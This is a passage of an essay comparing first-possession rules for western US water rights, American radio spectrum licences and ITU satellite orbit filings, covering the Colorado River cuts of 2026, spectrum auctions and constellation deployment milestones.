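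Such a lease is hard to arrange. Perhaps only 30 of the farmer's 50 units end up in the hay, and the other 20 drain back into the stream, where the 1900 user takes them. Western law generally forbids transfers that injure other users, so the farmer can lease only the 30. Someone has to measure that amount, and neighbours may dispute it in court. Farmers also keep irrigating poor fields because they could lose the water they don't use, although several states now protect users who conserve water or lease it out.

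### Why the rule spread, and what people built under it

Seventeen western states and four Canadian provinces adopted prior appropriation, either alone or alongside riparian rights. The driest states adopted it fastest. Farmers there often had good soil far from any stream, and the riparian system gave them no right to irrigate it.

Leonard and Libecap argue that prior appropriation not only let users move water but also encouraged them to invest in ditches. A long ditch is expensive, and its builders need to know that later arrivals will not take the water. Suppose the 1870 users in the table dig a ditch for 50 units. In a dry year under proportional sharing, they would get all 50 while alone on the stream, about 44 after the 1900 users arrive, and 27 after the 1950 user arrives. Under priority, they would get 50 in all three cases. A right to a definite quantity also made it easier for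 many farmers to pool their claims and share the cost of a ditch.

Leonard and Libecap assembled records of 7,800 water rights in Colorado, with data on soil, stream flow, crops and investment. They found that people preferred to stake claims near earlier claimants, although this put them lower in the queue for water. This was probably because neighbours could share a ditch. Early settlers may also have known which valleys were good from things the data don't record, but the pattern is still hard to explain if water was all that mattered.

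Leonard and Libecap estimate that, compared with the riparian system, prior appropriation doubled investment in irrigation works and contributed between 3 and 21 percent of western states' income in 1930. They do not argue that it was the best possible rule. Their data come only from Colorado, which rejected riparian rights early, so they had to infer what farmers would have built under a riparian system. The effect was smaller in older Hispanic communities, where farmers already had shared customs for managing ditches.

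By 1920 people had invested about $698 million, mostly private money, in western irrigation. The paper converts this to $823 billion in 2015 dollars, but the decimal point seems to be two places off. Prices rose roughly twelvefold between 1920 and 2015, so the figure should be about $8 billion.

Leonard and Libecap also think racing for claims wasted less of the water's value than critics of first possession suggest, because claimants and sites differed widely.

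### Was the rule meant to spread ownership?

Schorr (2005), in *Appropriation as Agrarianism*, concludes that the main aim of prior appropriation in Colorado was to spread ownership widely and keep capitalists from controlling the water. The evidence comes from the codes of Colorado's mining districts, its early statutes and its 1876 constitution. Both admirers and critics of prior appropriation usually see it instead as a rule for private enterprise. Colorado did more than any other state to shape the rule elsewhere.

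The target was the riparian landowner, because a few people who owned the banks of a stream in a dry valley could have controlled every farm in it. In *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* (1882), the Colorado Supreme Court abolished riparian rights. A ditch company had been carrying water out of one valley to farms in another, and landowners downstream had torn out part of its dam during a drought. The court ruled for the company because it had diverted the water first. Schorr reads this as a blow against property, since it opened the stream to people who owned no land beside it.

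Schorr's best evidence comes from three rules in Colorado's water law. The state declared unclaimed water public property, gave rights only to people who put water to use, and took those rights away from people who stopped using it. These rules make water harder to trade, and some economists treat them as flaws in an otherwise good system. They make more sense if lawmakers were trying to stop speculators from claiming a river and charging farmers for it.

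Schorr mainly describes what Coloradans intended, while Leonard and Libecap estimate what the rule did, so both can be right. But the rule could spread ownership only while there was water left to claim. Once users had claimed all of it, their priority dates protected them against everyone who came later. Today between 40 and 80 percent of the water used in the West still goes to agriculture, although the region's population has moved overwhelmingly to cities.

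### The Colorado River Compact

By the early 1920s, California was growing quickly and wanted a large dam on the Colorado River. The upstream states feared that California would claim most of the river before they needed the water. The Supreme Court made this a serious risk in June 1922, when it applied priority in a dispute between Wyoming and Colorado.

In November 1922, negotiators for the seven states agreed to divide the river in advance. The Colorado River Compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot, about 326,000 gallons, covers an acre to a depth of one foot. The Compact deliberately departed from first possession by reserving water for states that could not yet use it, and the Upper Basin has never used its full share.

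The negotiators thought the river carried at least 16.4 million acre-feet a year. Their records covered only about two decades, which tree rings later showed to be among the wettest in centuries. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing total allocations to 16.5 million.

*Colorado River Insights, 2026* (Colorado River Research Group, 2026) reports that the river's natural flow this century has been 21 percent below the twentieth-century average, and that it has averaged only 10.3 million acre-feet over the last seven years. The Compact contains no formula for reducing the two basins' shares. It requires the Upper Basin states not to cause the flow to the Lower Basin to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten-year period. Lower Basin states read this as a guarantee of that flow, while Upper Basin states reply that they are not causing the decline if it results from a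 warmer, drier climate.

### Imperial's senior right and Arizona's junior canal

The largest user of Colorado River water is the Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency that supplies farms in the desert of southern California. A private company began bringing river water there in 1901, and most of the district's right has that year as its priority date. The district can take up to 3.1 million acre-feet a year, which is more than Arizona's entire share and about ten times Nevada's. Nevada received only 300,000 acre-feet because Las Vegas had about 5,000 people when Congress settled the shares in 1928.

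Imperial's early start also helped its large farms. Federal law limited the water that later irrigation projects could supply to any one owner's land to what 160 acres needed, but in 1980 the Supreme Court held that the limit did not apply to land Imperial was already irrigating in 1929, so large farms there could keep their full supply. The district, rather than the farmers, holds the water right, though it does so for their benefit. The district's elected board controls the right and answers to voters in the towns as well as to farmers.

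Arizona objected to the Compact for more than 20 years, and in 1934 its governor sent the National Guard to stop work on a dam. The state needed federal money for a canal to carry river water to Phoenix and Tucson, and California's delegation in Congress could block the funding. Arizona got the money in 1968 by accepting that, in a shortage, the canal would lose water before California gave up any of its 4.4 million acre-feet. The canal, called the Central Arizona Project, was designed to carry 1.5 million acre-feet a year to three counties, according to *California, Arizona & Nevada Scramble To Stabilize Colorado River System* (Holloway, 2026). Millions of people now live in the area it supplies.

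Congress and the courts set each state's share without strictly following who claimed water first, while priority dates mostly govern users within a state. Arizona's canal is the main exception, because Arizona gave up its priority in a bargain.

### Tribal rights that began with the reservation

Tribes lived along these rivers before any miner or farmer had a priority date. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), settlers upstream of the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana argued that they had appropriated water from the Milk River before the tribes there were using it. The Supreme Court ruled that when the tribes and the government created the reservation in 1888, they had also reserved enough water to make it livable.

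A tribe does not have to divert water to hold a right under *Winters*, and cannot lose the right by leaving the water unused. The right dates from the creation of the reservation at the latest, which is often earlier than the oldest farms nearby. Recognising it can therefore give a tribe priority over existing users decades after they thought the order was settled. In 1963 the Supreme Court awarded about 900,000 acre-feet a year to five reservations on the lower Colorado, with priority dates as early as 1865.

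Getting water from these rights has been much harder. A tribe usually needs a lawsuit or a settlement to set the amount, then money for pipes and canals. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had no duty under an 1868 treaty to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo Nation, where many homes have no running water.

Settlements can also give up some of the advantage of being early. The Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, whose ancestors irrigated the desert for centuries, lost most of its river to upstream settlers in the late nineteenth century. A 2004 settlement entitled it to about 650,000 acre-feet a year, but almost half was to come through the Central Arizona Project, a canal with junior water rights.

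### Who bears the cuts after 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* explains that the river's main shortage rules, made in 2007 and 2019, expire at the end of 2026. The seven states failed to agree on long-term replacements. In August 2026, after the lowest winter snowpack on record, the Interior Department issued a ten-year framework but detailed rules for only 2027 and 2028.

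The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) cut the Lower Basin's supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, from 7.5 million to 6.25 million. The guidelines divide the cut in the way the Lower Basin states had negotiated three months earlier. The table's last column shows what each state would lose if all three gave up the same percentage.

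| State | Normal share (acre-feet) | Cut in 2027 and 2028 | Cut as a share of supply | Cut under equal percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% | 467,000 |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% | 733,000 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% | 50,000 |

If applied strictly, the 1968 bargain would have put the whole cut on Arizona and Nevada. California instead accepted 60 percent of the cut it would have taken if every state had lost the same percentage, so the deal falls between strict priority and proportional sharing. California's seniority still leaves it with about 293,000 acre-feet a year more than proportional sharing would, nearly as much as Nevada's normal supply.

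California had reasons to give way. A legal right to water is worth little if the reservoir is too low to release it, and Lake Mead reached a record low in August. A federal study in July also suggested that the Lower Basin could face much larger cuts, of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, according to Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026). Arizona had good reason to sign because, if the states do not complete their agreement, the interior secretary will divide the same total cut under existing law, which favours California.

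The cuts would keep Lower Basin use close to its recent level. The three states also agreed to save another 700,000 acre-feet over the two years, which brings the average reduction to 1.6 million a year. Coyote Gulch's *The Colorado River water supply crisis in a few graphs* (2026) shows that Lower Basin use has been 1.4 to 1.7 million acre-feet below the normal 7.5 million every year since 2023, including the forecast for 2026. The largest reductions came from Imperial and from users in Arizona.

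The Upper Basin states face no mandatory cuts. ABC News' *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts* (2026) attributes this to the Interior Department's weaker legal authority over that part of the river. But the government expects to release only 6 to 7 million acre-feet from Lake Powell, the reservoir between the basins, in the coming water year, below the usual target of at least 8.23 million. Several years of such releases would bring the ten-year total below 75 million and force the argument over what the Compact guarantees.

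Tribes that depend on junior water get some protection. The government will manage a pool of up to 450,000 acre-feet, partly to meet its obligations under tribal settlements. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the pool can also offset up to 25 percent of tribes' reduced entitlements.

The two-year plan has fairly broad support in the Lower Basin, but the ten-year framework is already being challenged in court. Corona (2026) reports in *Nevada sues over Colorado River plans, aiming to protect Las Vegas* that Nevada has sued, arguing that the federal plan could take two thirds of Las Vegas's water supply. Arizona announced in October that it would join the suit. Davis (2026) writes in *Arizona joins Nevada's lawsuit vs. US over Colorado River cuts* that the federal decision could eventually dry up the Central Arizona Project. The agency that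 runs the project's canal backs the two-year plan but has said it will not accept some of the conditions proposed for later years. In December it was waiting for the court's permission to join the case too.

### Paying senior users to take less

Cities and the federal government have increasingly bought water from senior users because taking it would mean a long fight. In 2003 the Imperial Irrigation District agreed to send San Diego up to 200,000 acre-feet a year, at an initial price of $258 an acre-foot. In 2023 Arizona, California and Nevada promised to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, and the federal government agreed to pay for 2.3 million of those acre-feet.

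The Imperial Irrigation District got a particularly good price for saving water. In 2024 it agreed to save up to 700,000 acre-feet through 2026 for nearly $780 an acre-foot, or more than $500 million for the full amount. Its farmers normally pay the district about $20 an acre-foot. Some of the difference covers costs, because a farmer who stops watering hay in midsummer loses part of the crop, and other savings require new equipment. But much of the payment reflects the seniority of Imperial's water rights, which date from 1901.

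Early tribal water rights can also bring in money once they are legally secure. In 2023 the federal government agreed to pay the Gila River Indian Community up to $150 million over three years to leave 375,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead, or $400 an acre-foot.

People without water rights can lose from these deals and generally have no say in them. When a farmer leaves a field dry, the farmworkers lose wages. Less irrigation in the Imperial Valley also reduces the runoff that feeds the Salton Sea, a large lake. As the lake shrinks, wind blows dust from the exposed lakebed into nearby towns.

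The federal payments have bought only temporary water savings. They don't change the priority dates or the size of the rights, so a government that wants the same water in 2029 may have to pay for it again.

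## Radio spectrum in the United States

In the 1920s American radio stations claimed frequencies by using them first, much as western farmers had claimed water. Congress refused to treat those claims as property, but it let the leading stations keep broadcasting for free. The government assigned later frequencies by official selection, lottery and auction, so radio allows a fairly direct comparison of these methods.

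### What a licence allows

A radio transmitter sends out a wave at a set frequency, which is the number of times the wave oscillates per second. A receiver picks out one frequency and filters out the rest. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, the receiver picks up both waves added together and cannot separate them, so listeners hear a jumble. Stations far enough apart can share a frequency without interfering with each other. Broadcasting does not use up or degrade a frequency, so another station can use it once the first stops transmitting.

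A spectrum right lets its holder transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area and keeps other people off them. American licences usually gave much less than ownership. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) calls them "use permits", because they also specified the service and the equipment. A television station could not stop broadcasting and use its channel for mobile phones, even if phones would have earned far more.

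### The Oak Leaves ruling

Commercial broadcasting began in 1920. Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department licensed stations under a 1912 law and generally protected whoever had used a frequency first. By the mid-1920s there was a resale market. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) describes how newcomers bought existing stations and asked the department to transfer the licences, which it usually did.

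Two court rulings undermined this system. In 1923 a federal court held that Hoover could not refuse a company a licence and had to find it a wavelength, according to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*. In 1926 another court held that he had no power to assign wavelengths or hours of operation. Hoover stopped enforcing the assignments on July 9, 1926, and some stations moved onto frequencies others were using.

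The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had broadcast at about 990 kilohertz since December 1925 and had an audience of more than 500,000. Moultry's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc* recounts that a competitor moved to within 50 kilohertz of WGN's frequency in September 1926. The *Tribune* sued, arguing that it had used the frequency first, had spent money on the station, and had listeners who knew where to find it on the dial. An Illinois court ordered the competitor to stay at least 50 kilohertz away.

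The ruling applied the principle of first possession to the airwaves. It came from only one county court, but the magazine Radio Broadcast reported that other courts were also upholding priority. Station owners and politicians described these claims in frontier terms such as "homesteaded rights" and "squatter's sovereignty".

Congress moved quickly to block claims to wavelengths based on earlier use. In December 1926 it passed a resolution, preserved in the U.S. Code, that denied a licence to anyone who would not sign away all such claims. One senator wanted to bring them into the open "now, and not 25 years from now". The Radio Act of February 23, 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which could license stations when this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act gave broadcasters no ownership of frequencies, but those with licences paid nothing to use them.

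### Cure for disorder, or a deal with incumbents?

The traditional explanation is that stations were drowning each other out and Congress had to restore order. The Supreme Court gave this account in 1943, reasoning that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. In *The Federal Communications Commission*, Coase (1959) argued that this reasoning was mistaken because almost everything people want is scarce. People use ownership and prices to settle conflicts over land, such as whether a field should be used for wheat or parking, and Coase argued that they could do the same for frequencies.

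Hazlett argues that Congress made no mistake. Members discussed the *Oak Leaves* ruling in debate. The worst disorder lasted only seven months and began when Hoover stopped enforcing the existing assignments. Commercial broadcasters were also the first to suggest the "public interest" test.

Broadcasters had reason to prefer a free licence to ownership, because ownership by first use would have exposed them to competition. Suppose ten stations serve a city and five more frequencies are empty. If first use conferred ownership, anyone could start broadcasting on the empty frequencies and compete for listeners. A regulator that issues licences can prevent this by leaving those frequencies empty. In Hazlett's account, established stations gained this protection, and politicians gained influence over what the stations broadcast, since a station that needs its licence renewed has reason not to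 offend them.

It is unclear whether Hoover failed to act because he wanted a crisis or because he had run out of legal authority. He wanted a new law, and disorder made one more likely. He could have appealed or asked stations to cooperate voluntarily, but he had also just lost in court.

Moss and Fein agree that Congress understood the alternative, but think members rejected it for fear of concentrated political power. One representative called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future". Someone who disliked a city's newspapers could start another, but nobody could start another station once the frequencies were full. If rights were freely tradable, a single company might buy them all. Moss and Fein compare this to a market in votes, which would also give a scarce resource to the highest bidder.

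Speeches are weak evidence of motive, but the 1927 Act also barred foreigners from holding broadcasting licences. The ban reduced the number of potential buyers for a station, so incumbents had little reason to ask for it. Probably both motives mattered. The new regulators favoured popular commercial stations over marginal ones, many of them non-profit. Congress nevertheless re-enacted the whole law in 1934. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats the re-enactment as evidence of what Congress had wanted. If the aim was a wide range of voices, the law did badly. The federal judge David Bazelon later complained of "the domination of three large, but virtually identical networks".

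### Free licences, at a price to the next owner

From 1927, the regulator held a comparative hearing whenever several applicants wanted the same frequency, and chose the one it thought would serve the public best. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over this job in 1934. Essential Scholars (2023) notes that existing operators consistently opposed new applicants and that regulators rarely let the newcomers in. The economist Harvey Levin estimated that about 80 percent of the profits of VHF television stations, then the main kind, were economic rent from their licences.

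Like a recipient of free land, the first licensee could capture much of this rent by selling the station, because the price included the value of the licence. Revoking the licence after the sale would have hurt the buyer, who had received no windfall.

In 1951 a law student, Leo Herzel, proposed auctioning licences, and Coase developed the case in 1959. Since licensees could already sell their stations, an auction would only make the first sale happen earlier and give the proceeds to the public. When Coase presented the idea to the FCC, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

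People had proposed charging for licences since 1927, and in 1932 the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so. In the 1970s the FCC imposed fees on its own authority, but the courts made it refund them. Hazlett thinks Congress resisted charging because free licences gave it influence over broadcasters. His explanation fits the eventual reform, which introduced auctions for phone services but initially excluded over-the-air radio and television. It fits the lotteries less well, because a random draw gives politicians no more influence than an auction does, and raises no money.

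### The mobile-phone lotteries

In the early 1980s the FCC had to award two mobile-phone licences in each of 734 local markets, one of them reserved for a local telephone company. The FCC used comparative hearings for the first 30 markets, then turned to lotteries because hearings for the rest would have been too much work. Congress had allowed lotteries in 1981 but refused to allow auctions.

Each citizen could enter once per market. Applicants were supposed to show that they could build and run a phone network, and so-called application mills sold them the engineering and financial paperwork they needed to show this. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates the wasteful spending at $500 million to $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application, and says the Treasury lost several times that amount by not selling the licences.

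Many winners had no intention of running a phone company. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Winners of Georgia's land lotteries could also sell at once, but almost every eligible man entered those lotteries, and they involved little paperwork. The mobile-phone lotteries spread the prizes among strangers at a much higher cost, and phone companies then spent years buying licences from the winners to assemble larger networks.

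### Auctions from 1994

Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993. The first auction began on July 25, 1994. It offered ten nationwide licences for paging and similar services and raised $617 million over 47 rounds of bidding. By April 1996, winning bids had passed $20 billion. The government did not collect all of it, because the FCC let some small firms pay in instalments, and several went bankrupt.

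The auctions applied only to new licences, so holders of existing licences could renew them without bidding. Some applicants still waiting for a lottery draw also kept their place. Congress extended auctions to new commercial radio and television stations in 1997, but existing stations kept their channels.

### Buying television stations off the air

By the 2010s, phone carriers wanted frequencies that television stations were using. Most viewers had cable or satellite service, so many of these channels would have been worth more to a carrier. A simple private sale was impossible because a television licence did not allow phone service, and a carrier needed the same frequencies across a wide area. In 2012 Congress authorised an "incentive auction", in which stations could choose whether to sell. It ran from 2016 to 2017 as follows:

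1. The FCC set a target for how much spectrum to clear, and offered each station an opening price to give up its channel. A station that gave up its channel could stay on the air by sharing another station's. Stations could also take less money to move to a less desirable channel.
2. The FCC lowered the prices round by round. A station could drop out at any point and stay on the air.
3. Software kept checking whether each station still in the bidding could fit into the channels that would remain for television. When a station no longer fitted, its price stopped falling and it became a provisional seller.
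4. Carriers bid for the frequencies that the sales would free. If their bids did not cover the stations' prices and the other costs, the FCC reduced the target and ran both sides again.
5. Once the bids were high enough, the FCC paid the sellers and "repacked" the other stations, moving them to new channels where necessary to leave one continuous block for the carriers.

Suppose three stations serve a city and only two channels will remain. The price starts at $100 million and falls. One station drops out at $60 million and another at $40 million, which fills the two channels. The third then has to sell, and it receives $40 million even if it would have accepted $10 million.

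The first attempt failed because stations wanted $86.4 billion to clear 126 megahertz (a measure of the width of a frequency range), and carriers offered about $23 billion. The fourth attempt succeeded with a target of 84 megahertz, which needed fewer sellers. Carriers bid $19.8 billion. The 175 selling stations received $10.05 billion, including $304 million for one station, and the Treasury received about $7.3 billion. Most of the rest paid for nearly a thousand other stations to change channels.

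Some of these sellers had bought their stations at prices that reflected the value of the channel, so the payments were not all profit from free licences. The original licensees had already taken part of that value when they sold.

### Paying satellite operators to move

The C-band is a range of frequencies that satellite operators use to deliver programmes to television and radio stations. The operators obtained their rights without an auction, through the FCC and an international filing system. In 2020 the FCC decided to move them out of the lower part of the band and sell 280 megahertz of it to phone carriers.

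The operators had proposed selling the frequencies privately, but the FCC rejected this and ordered them to move. It made the carriers reimburse the operators' costs and pay them extra for leaving early. Via Satellite's *FCC Approves a New C-Band Auction* (2026) puts the extra payments at $9.7 billion, mostly to SES and Intelsat, which have since become one company. The carriers also bid about $81 billion in the auction.

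Excluding moving costs, the satellite operators received about a tenth of what the carriers paid, whereas television stations received about half. The two bands differed in many ways, but an important reason for the gap is that Congress had let television stations refuse to sell. The FCC could order the satellite operators to leave, so it was paying them mainly to leave sooner.

The same operators are about to be paid again. In July 2026 the FCC's *Report and Order, Order of Proposed Modification, and Order on Reconsideration* (2026) set out plans to sell another 160 megahertz, from the upper C-band. Advanced Television's *FCC explains C-band incentives* (2026) gives the bonuses for clearing it on schedule:

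| Operator | First deadline | Final deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SES | $4.373 billion | $1.23 billion | $5.60 billion |
| Eutelsat | $393 million | $111 million | $504 million |
| Telesat | $147 million | $42 million | $189 million |

The total is about $6.3 billion, or $39 million for each megahertz sold, compared with $35 million in 2020. That increase is smaller than general inflation between the two decisions. The winning bidders will also pay to move the operators' services, which the FCC expects to cost $4 billion to $5 billion. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*, reports that bidding starts on April 27, 2027, and that incumbents estimate their moving costs at $4.33 billion. The FCC expects the frequencies to sell for well above the combined cost.

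### Licence sales in 2025 and 2026

The FCC's power to hold auctions lapsed in 2023, and Congress restored it in July 2025. The first auction afterwards, in June 2026, offered 200 licences that had been idle for more than ten years, according to Telecompaper's *FCC starts auction of 200 5G-grade spectrum licences*. It raised about $3.5 billion, of which up to $3.3 billion will repay a Treasury loan for replacing Huawei and other high-risk network equipment (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out Huawei*).

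Private sales were much larger. EchoStar, the parent of the satellite-television company Dish, sold $40 billion of licences to AT&T and SpaceX. AT&T paid $23 billion for 50 megahertz across the country, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion*. The purchase included frequencies that television stations had given up in the incentive auction.

EchoStar's gain depended on how it had obtained each licence. Dish had paid the government about $6.2 billion in 2017 for frequencies formerly used for television, and about $7.3 billion in a later auction for the other frequencies that AT&T bought. If Dish had invested that money at 5 percent a year, it would have had around $19 billion by 2026, so most of AT&T's $23 billion only matched what an ordinary investment would have produced.

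Most of the frequencies in the $17 billion sale to SpaceX, by contrast, came from two bankrupt satellite companies that had not bought them at auction. Dish acquired the companies in 2012 for about $2.8 billion, and later that year the FCC allowed ground-based phone service on the same frequencies. Dish bought the remaining frequencies at auction for about $1.6 billion. At 5 percent a year, the combined cost would have grown to a little over $8 billion by the time of the sale, about half the sale price. The rule change raised the value of a right that Dish already held, and the government collected only part of the increase.

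These figures leave out the billions that EchoStar spent building a phone network. Dish had promised to run a nationwide network as a condition of a 2020 merger that cut the number of major carriers from four to three. Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reports that a federal judge released Dish from that promise after the licence sales.

Resold licences can go to newcomers as well as to the old carriers. In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy more licences, which it said would let it become a major mobile carrier, according to CBS News' *SpaceX says Starlink is set to become a "major mobile carrier"*. A newcomer with many billions of dollars can still enter the market a century after the first claims.

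### Who received the value

Nobody has a complete account of how the value of American spectrum has been divided. Early broadcasters and lottery winners took most of the initial value of their licences, but much of the broadcasters' share is hard to trace because it was included in the price of old station sales. The value of frequencies that carriers bought at auction is easier to trace. The FCC's auctions have raised more than $230 billion since 1994, although part of that went to incumbents who gave up their frequencies. The public usually collects only once, because licences normally renew without another auction and any later rise in value goes to whoever holds them.

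Later buyers have had mixed results. Those who paid full price for a television station or phone licence gained only if it turned out to be worth more than the market expected. Buyers did best when the government later let them put their licences to a more valuable use, as happened with Dish's satellite frequencies.

The public benefits from the use of spectrum as well as from its sale. The FCC cites an estimate that opening the upper C-band could give consumers $388 billion in benefits beyond what they pay for service. The study behind it was done for CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, so the estimate may well be too high. But if it is even roughly right, the public may have lost less from the free licences of the 1927 system than from the decades in which frequencies stayed empty or tied to an old use while other people could have put them to better use.

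## Satellite orbits and their frequencies

A national regulator can license a frequency only within its country's borders, but one satellite's signal can reach a third of the Earth. Governments therefore settle competing claims to satellite frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Most of these frequencies go to whoever files first, though some governments have fought that rule since the 1970s.

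### Why positions above the equator are scarce

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot on the ground. A rooftop dish can point at it and never move, which made the orbit ideal for television.

There is only one geostationary ring. It has plenty of physical room, since one degree of it is more than 700 kilometres long, but a dish has trouble separating two satellites that use the same frequencies and are close together in the sky. If satellites on the same frequencies have to be two degrees apart, the ring can hold only 180 of them, and many of the positions are over oceans with few customers. Satellites on different frequencies can share a position, so operators claim a position and a set of frequencies together.

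Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 kilometres. ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* explains that satellites there move relative to the ground, so an operator needs a constellation of many satellites to provide continuous service. The lower altitude does, however, reduce signal delay. A low-orbit operator doesn't need one particular orbital position, but its satellites pass over most of the world and can interfere with other networks almost anywhere.

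### From filing to registration

Companies cannot file with the ITU themselves, so a government files for them. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the usual steps:

1. The government sends the ITU a coordination request that describes the planned orbit and frequencies. The date of receipt fixes the network's place in the queue.
2. ITU staff check the request, identify the governments it may affect and publish it. Other governments then have four months to comment.
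3. The newcomer negotiates with governments that filed earlier. It may have to reduce its power, change frequencies or cover a smaller area.
4. The government submits the final details, and the ITU enters them in the Master International Frequency Register.
5. The operator brings the network into use, at the latest seven years after the first filing. For a geostationary network, this means keeping a working satellite at the position for 90 days in a row.

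Suppose one country files for a position in January and another files in March for the same frequencies one degree away. The second country has to negotiate with the first, even if its own satellite is ready and the first country has built nothing. If the first country still has no satellite there after seven years, its claim lapses.

Registration gives a satellite network priority, which means governments that file later have to take the network into account and avoid causing it harmful interference. Registration does not confer ownership of the orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space. But an operator can keep the registration when it replaces a satellite at the same position, so priority can outlast several satellites.

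The rule disadvantages latecomers somewhat less than western water law does. According to the ITU's guide to the system, both sides must try to resolve a conflict, with the aim of making entry easier for the newcomer. If negotiations fail, the newcomer can sometimes register anyway, as long as it eliminates any harmful interference it causes. An incumbent therefore cannot always block a newcomer, though few investors would want to pay for a satellite that might have to stop transmitting.

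### The Bogotá Declaration

Most countries had no satellites in the 1970s and could see the useful positions filling up. In December 1976, seven equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, in the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy, lists them as Colombia, Ecuador, Congo, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire, with Brazil as an observer.

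Their claim resembled a streamside landowner's claim to the water. They told the ITU that anyone needed their permission before placing a satellite above them. A 1978 study in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* cites a source that describes the declaration as a counterweight to "de facto appropriation by states with advanced technology".

To get around the Outer Space Treaty, the equatorial countries argued that the orbit was not part of outer space, because it existed only through the Earth's gravity. This argument was weak because every Earth orbit depends on gravity, and the pull comes from the whole planet, not just from the country underneath. The declaration would also have done little for poor countries away from the equator, which would have had to ask Colombia or Kenya for a position instead of negotiating with whoever had filed first.

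Countries with satellites rejected the claim, and *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) reports that ITU conferences debated it in the 1980s without taking it seriously. Colombia kept raising it, and at the ITU's 2015 conference, 17 governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Germany, stated for the record that they still did not recognise it.

### A position for every country

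The broader complaint about first-come filing had more success. Between 1977 and 1988, governments agreed on plans that set aside geostationary positions and frequencies for individual countries, first for broadcasting and then for other communications. The broadcasting plans generally give each country in Europe and Africa 10 channels at one position, and each country in Asia and the Pacific 12. A country can start using its reservation at any time, so the plans, like the Colorado River Compact, protect users who are not yet ready to use their share.

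Many of the reserved positions have never held a satellite. A country with a reservation still has to pay for a satellite and its launch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The reservations also generally cover only a country's own territory, and a small country may have too few customers to repay that cost. Commercial operators usually prefer a beam that covers a whole region.

Some reservations have been useful to foreign companies. In 2011 the satellite operator SES launched a satellite to a Mexican broadcasting position and leased its capacity to the American company EchoStar. Such an arrangement can bring a country some income or service even if it doesn't build a satellite.

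Other operators can add networks in the reserved bands if they stay compatible with the national reservations. Over time, the added networks badly degraded the broadcasting reservations of several dozen developing countries, and in 2019 governments gave those countries a special chance to apply for replacements. It seems that someone has to keep defending a reservation if no satellite is using it.

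### Tonga and paper satellites

Around 1990 the Pacific kingdom of Tonga, which had about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions at the suggestion of an American entrepreneur. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran much of the world's international satellite service, objected that Tonga wanted the positions only to rent them out. Tonga reduced its claim and ended up with six, which it offered to satellite companies for about $2 million a year each.

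First-come filing had worked for a small country because filing cost little. The low cost also encouraged paper satellites, networks that exist only as filings. A paper satellite can delay real ones, because every later applicant has to coordinate with it. By 2002, Oberst thought the ITU's procedures had obviously failed to keep up with the number of paper satellites.

Governments found several ways to prolong a claim. A conference paper from the ITU (2015) describes some that sent in a new preliminary notice every 18 months, which left later applicants unsure what they would have to work around. It also points out that governments did not have to withdraw a filing early, even if they had given up on the satellite.

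The ITU tightened the rules in stages. It began charging for filings and asking for details of the satellite's manufacturer and launch, and it cut the maximum time from nine years to seven. It added the 90-day requirement in 2012, and in 2015 governments told ITU staff to investigate when reliable information suggested that a satellite was not where its government had reported it.

Even an operator with a real satellite can use it to hold more than one orbital position. The operator can keep the satellite at one position for 90 days, then suspend use there for up to three years and move the satellite to another. Governments have had to disclose such moves since 2015, but the rules do not ban them.

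### What happens to a constellation that falls behind

Large constellations created a bigger loophole, because an operator could file for thousands of satellites and meet the seven-year deadline by launching one. At a 2019 conference, governments added deployment milestones for constellations in the main commercial bands. De Selding reported in *International regulators adopt deployment-milestone regulations for satellite constellations* that governments hoped to weed out planned networks that would reserve frequencies but never be built.

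An operator now has to launch 10 percent of its constellation within nine years of filing, 50 percent within 12 and all of it within 14. If it misses a milestone, the ITU keeps the registration but reduces the number of satellites it covers. The new limit is ten times the number in orbit if the operator misses the first milestone, twice the number in orbit if it misses the second, and the number in orbit if it misses the third. The table shows what happens to an operator that files for 10,000 satellites and misses all three.

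| Years after filing | Satellites required | Satellites in orbit | Registration reduced to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
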